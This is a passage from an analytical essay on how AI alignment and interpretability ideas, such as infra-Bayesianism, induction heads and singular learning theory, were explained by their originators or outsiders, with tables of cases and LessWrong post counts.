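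| Mesa-optimisation | Harth's post (2020) | About a year | Outsider | One argument, after publication | A wrong label, a shortened condition, a faulty argument | Unknown |
| Induction heads | The originators' articles (2021–22) | None | The originators | Built in | A diagram that a software bug had distorted | Nanda moved to another company and led a team there |
| Global workspace in language models | Anthropic's post (2026) | None | The originators' company | Built in, plus invited critics of the paper | Left out one way in which the comparison fails | Too recent |
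| Finite factored sets | Garrabrant's talk; Wache's pictures (2022) | 19 months for Wache | Outsider | Garrabrant gave feedback | None on record | Unknown |
| Singular learning theory | Järviniemi's dialogue (2024); Carroll's series (2023) | 14 years for Carroll | Student of Murfet, who had learned the theory from Watanabe's book | Murfet, not Watanabe | A disputed account of classical theory | Carroll became a researcher on the theory |
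| Eliciting latent knowledge | The report by Christiano and colleagues; a contest-inspired summary (2022) | None; some months for the summary | The originators; an outsider | None on record for the summary | One reversed detail in the summary | Unknown for the summary's writer |

This selection of cases could mislead in several ways. Every idea in it found an explainer, so it excludes any that died because nobody explained them. Most of the explainers wrote on public forums where the comments survive. Choosing the recommended text for each case also leaves out most of the weak attempts, such as Kirchner's post on infra-Bayesianism, so the outsiders look better than they were on average.

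The nine cases are also not independent. Christiano originated two of them and Anthropic produced two. Wentworth originated another. He also called for distillers, offered a prize for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism and led the workshop in which Wache wrote. If his taste in explanations is unusual, it has influenced several of the cases.

### Counting the popular explanations

Counting posts avoids relying on the same nine stories, though it has its own bias. LessWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page lists posts that members have tagged as explanations or as advice on explaining, with each post's points. The top of the list in May 2026, well over a hundred entries, included 26 posts with at least 100 points. Seventeen of these were about teaching, general subjects or the writer's own argument, or surveyed many people's work. The other nine each set out one identifiable idea or agenda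 in alignment or interpretability.

| Idea explained | Writer | Points | Relation to the originator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner | 251 | Outsiders |
| A flaw in an idealised method of prediction | Mark Xu | 181 | Collaborator |
| A plan for alignment by davidad, a researcher | Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin | 167 | Outsiders |
| Shard theory, on how training gives rise to values | Lawrence Chan | 150 | Outsider |
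| Infra-Bayesianism (videos) | Jack Parker and colleagues | 140 | Collaborators |
| Induction heads | Callum McDougall | 135 | Outsider |
| Singular learning theory | Olli Järviniemi | 114 | Outsider |
| Kosoy's research agenda (a reading list) | Vanessa Kosoy | 108 | Originator |
| Imitative generalisation | Beth Barnes | 107 | Unclear |

Of the nine explanations, five are by outsiders, two are by collaborators, one is by an originator, and one could be by either a collaborator or an outsider. The sorting is based on who is known to have worked with whom, not on acknowledgements, so an "outsider" may have had some help. Xu counts as a collaborator because Wentworth describes him as working with Christiano, and Parker's team counts as one because Appel mentored it.

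The choice of what to include matters too. The highest-scoring post, with 348 points, corrects a general misconception about how reward works in training, and it has no single originator to sort by. Someone else might add Nate Soares's post on why an AI would kill people, which would give originators a second entry. Wache's post, whose 174 points would have put it third, isn't counted.

The tag favours outsiders because individual members apply it, as its history on LessWrong shows, and people seldom think of an originator's own introduction as a distillation. Garrabrant's first post and ARC's report are explanations, but neither appears among these entries. The count therefore doesn't measure how often originators explain their own work. Outsiders did write most of the well-liked posts that readers regard as distillations, and one of them, Chan, contributed to two of the top four.

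### After the call for distillers

Popular posts are a selection from a much larger group. In a later review of *Call For Distillers*, one reader described a "Distillation Wave" in which some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and said they now flinched at titles containing the word "distillation". The reviewer thought this happened because people often write a distillation while trying to understand something. This is a reasonable way to learn, and the reviewer believed they had once recommended it, but most people who do it aren't yet skilled, so good distillations became harder to find. The reviewer pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers, but the contests and training exercises that followed produced distillations without necessarily producing anyone who specialised in them.

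The reviewer's view that most of these posts made little impression is one person's, but the tag's list allows a rough check. Between the call and the end of 2022, eight tagged posts explained alignment work and had "distillation" or "distilled" in their titles. Seven of them have between 7 and 42 points. The eighth, Chan's on shard theory, has 150, and Chan also called it a "critical appraisal". Points depend on how popular the subject and the writer already are, and Larsen's post on infra-Bayesianism has only 42 even though its readers liked it. Still, the figures are consistent with the reviewer's view.

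The reviewer's explanation also fits the summary of ARC's report, because the summary's writer was still unsure of a passage when publishing it. Wache's post fits less well, because it came out of the kind of training exercise the reviewer blamed, yet readers rated it above Garrabrant's original. She had an experienced workshop leader and comments from the originator and at least four other people, which contest entrants may not have had. The reviewer's complaint may therefore apply mainly to learners who publish without help.

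### Theories and experiments

The table suggests that outsiders explain theories developed by one or two people, while teams explain their own experiments. Amplification, infra-Bayesianism, natural abstractions, finite factored sets and singular learning theory each came from one or two people, and outsiders have explained all of them. The two experimental results, on induction heads and the global workspace, came from large teams whose members explained them in detail from the start.

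But both of those teams were at Anthropic, so we can't tell from the table whether running experiments made the difference or having Olah and a company's staff and software did. An experiment by a lone researcher would help, but none of the nine cases is one. ARC's report comes closest to a test from the theoretical side. It reached readers in much the same way as Anthropic's work, with illustrations and a team that could answer questions, and its writers already had practice at explaining. That suggests the team's size and skills matter more than whether it runs experiments, since a theorist working alone has to take time from research for each explanation, while a group can give the job to whoever does it best.

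Outsiders also explain team experiments. McDougall's illustrated account of induction heads, one of the nine popular posts, came out more than a year after the originators' article, so it supplemented an existing explanation.

### What an author check catches

Few people can recognise a misreading of new research, so an explanation that no originator examined tends to have no recorded errors, whether or not it is accurate. Counting known errors would therefore misleadingly suggest that author checks do harm. For example, the explanation with the most corrections on record is Nguyen's account of amplification, part of which Christiano went through sentence by sentence.

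Comparisons within a case are more reliable. Christiano's check kept serious errors out of Zhu's FAQ. He also made corrections to half of Nguyen's account, while readers' questions about the other half remained unsettled. Harth's faulty argument stood until a reader happened to ask Hubinger about it. These cases are evidence that checks remove misreadings of what the originator meant.

Having an originator or a sympathetic expert check an explanation does less to catch errors that aren't misreadings of the work. The errors in Wentworth's proof sketches and in the diagram of induction heads were the originators' own, and an originator who hasn't yet found a mistake will approve an accurate description of it. If the reader who complained of a strawman was right, Carroll's weak point was his account of the rival theory. Murfet was well placed to correct him on Watanabe, but a sympathetic reader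 is less likely to notice an unfair description of a rival theory. Someone from classical learning theory would have been a better checker for that part.

A check also has to lead to a change, which apparently never happened with the error that Christiano knew about in Cotra's summary.

### Explainers who become researchers

Cotra, Xu, Appel and Carroll each explained someone else's idea and later did their own research on that idea or with its originator. Miles, who continued to make videos, is the clearest exception. Chan, Lang and Jenner proved theorems while explaining Wentworth's, so they did research and explanation together.

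The pattern is probably real but weaker than the table suggests. Four of the nine rows include at least one writer whose later work is unknown, and the writers who went into research are the easiest to trace because they have papers and staff pages. Many also wrote explanations as a way into research. Xu did so by Wentworth's account, and SERI MATS made distillation part of its training for the same reason. Explaining may have helped them become researchers, or they may have been headed for research anyway.

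Carroll partly reversed this order, doing research before explaining it. He had written a thesis on the theory in 2021, and in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* he describes the series as putting the thesis's findings in "a more palatable format". He later distilled another paper, about how a small model's structure changes in stages, so doing research didn't stop him from explaining.

Explainers who move into research can bring their skill with them. ARC's report was unusually readable for a first account of a research problem, and two of its three writers had already learned to explain Christiano's ideas. A field that loses explainers to research may get better-written research, but this doesn't help newcomers to older ideas.

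### Waiting for the idea to settle

The infra-Bayesianism case suggests that a good explanation has to wait until the idea stops changing, but the other cases support this only in part. Watanabe's main theorems had been in print for 14 years when Carroll explained them to alignment researchers, so even a settled theory can wait a long time for an explanation. Those readers had lacked a reason to care until Oldenziel's question and Murfet's change of mind gave them one. ARC, meanwhile, published a clear account of a problem that was entirely unsolved. Less has to be settled to state a problem than to state a theory, since a new proposal or counterexample adds to the account without making the vault and the diamond obsolete.

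Explainers can also choose to cover the parts of a subject that are settled. Carroll distinguished Watanabe's proven theorems from their speculative uses, and dropped a planned post on alignment when the new agenda appeared separately. Gelb kept to the simpler sets until her last part. Harth could not do this with inner alignment, because the definition itself was disputed.

Judgments about which explanation is best are also biased, because people make them years later. By then, an explanation of a theory that kept changing is out of date, however good it was when it appeared, and the explanations that survive will seem to have been well timed.

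Most of the later explanations were written for a particular occasion. Carroll published for a summit, Wache wrote in a workshop, Nguyen wrote during a fellowship, Parker's team worked through a summer programme, and contests prompted two of the accounts of ARC's problem. Each time, somebody had set aside time or money, or fixed a date, for work that the originator had no immediate reason to do. The contests show that these occasions didn't guarantee quality, but the timing of the explanations followed them more closely than it followed the state of the theory.
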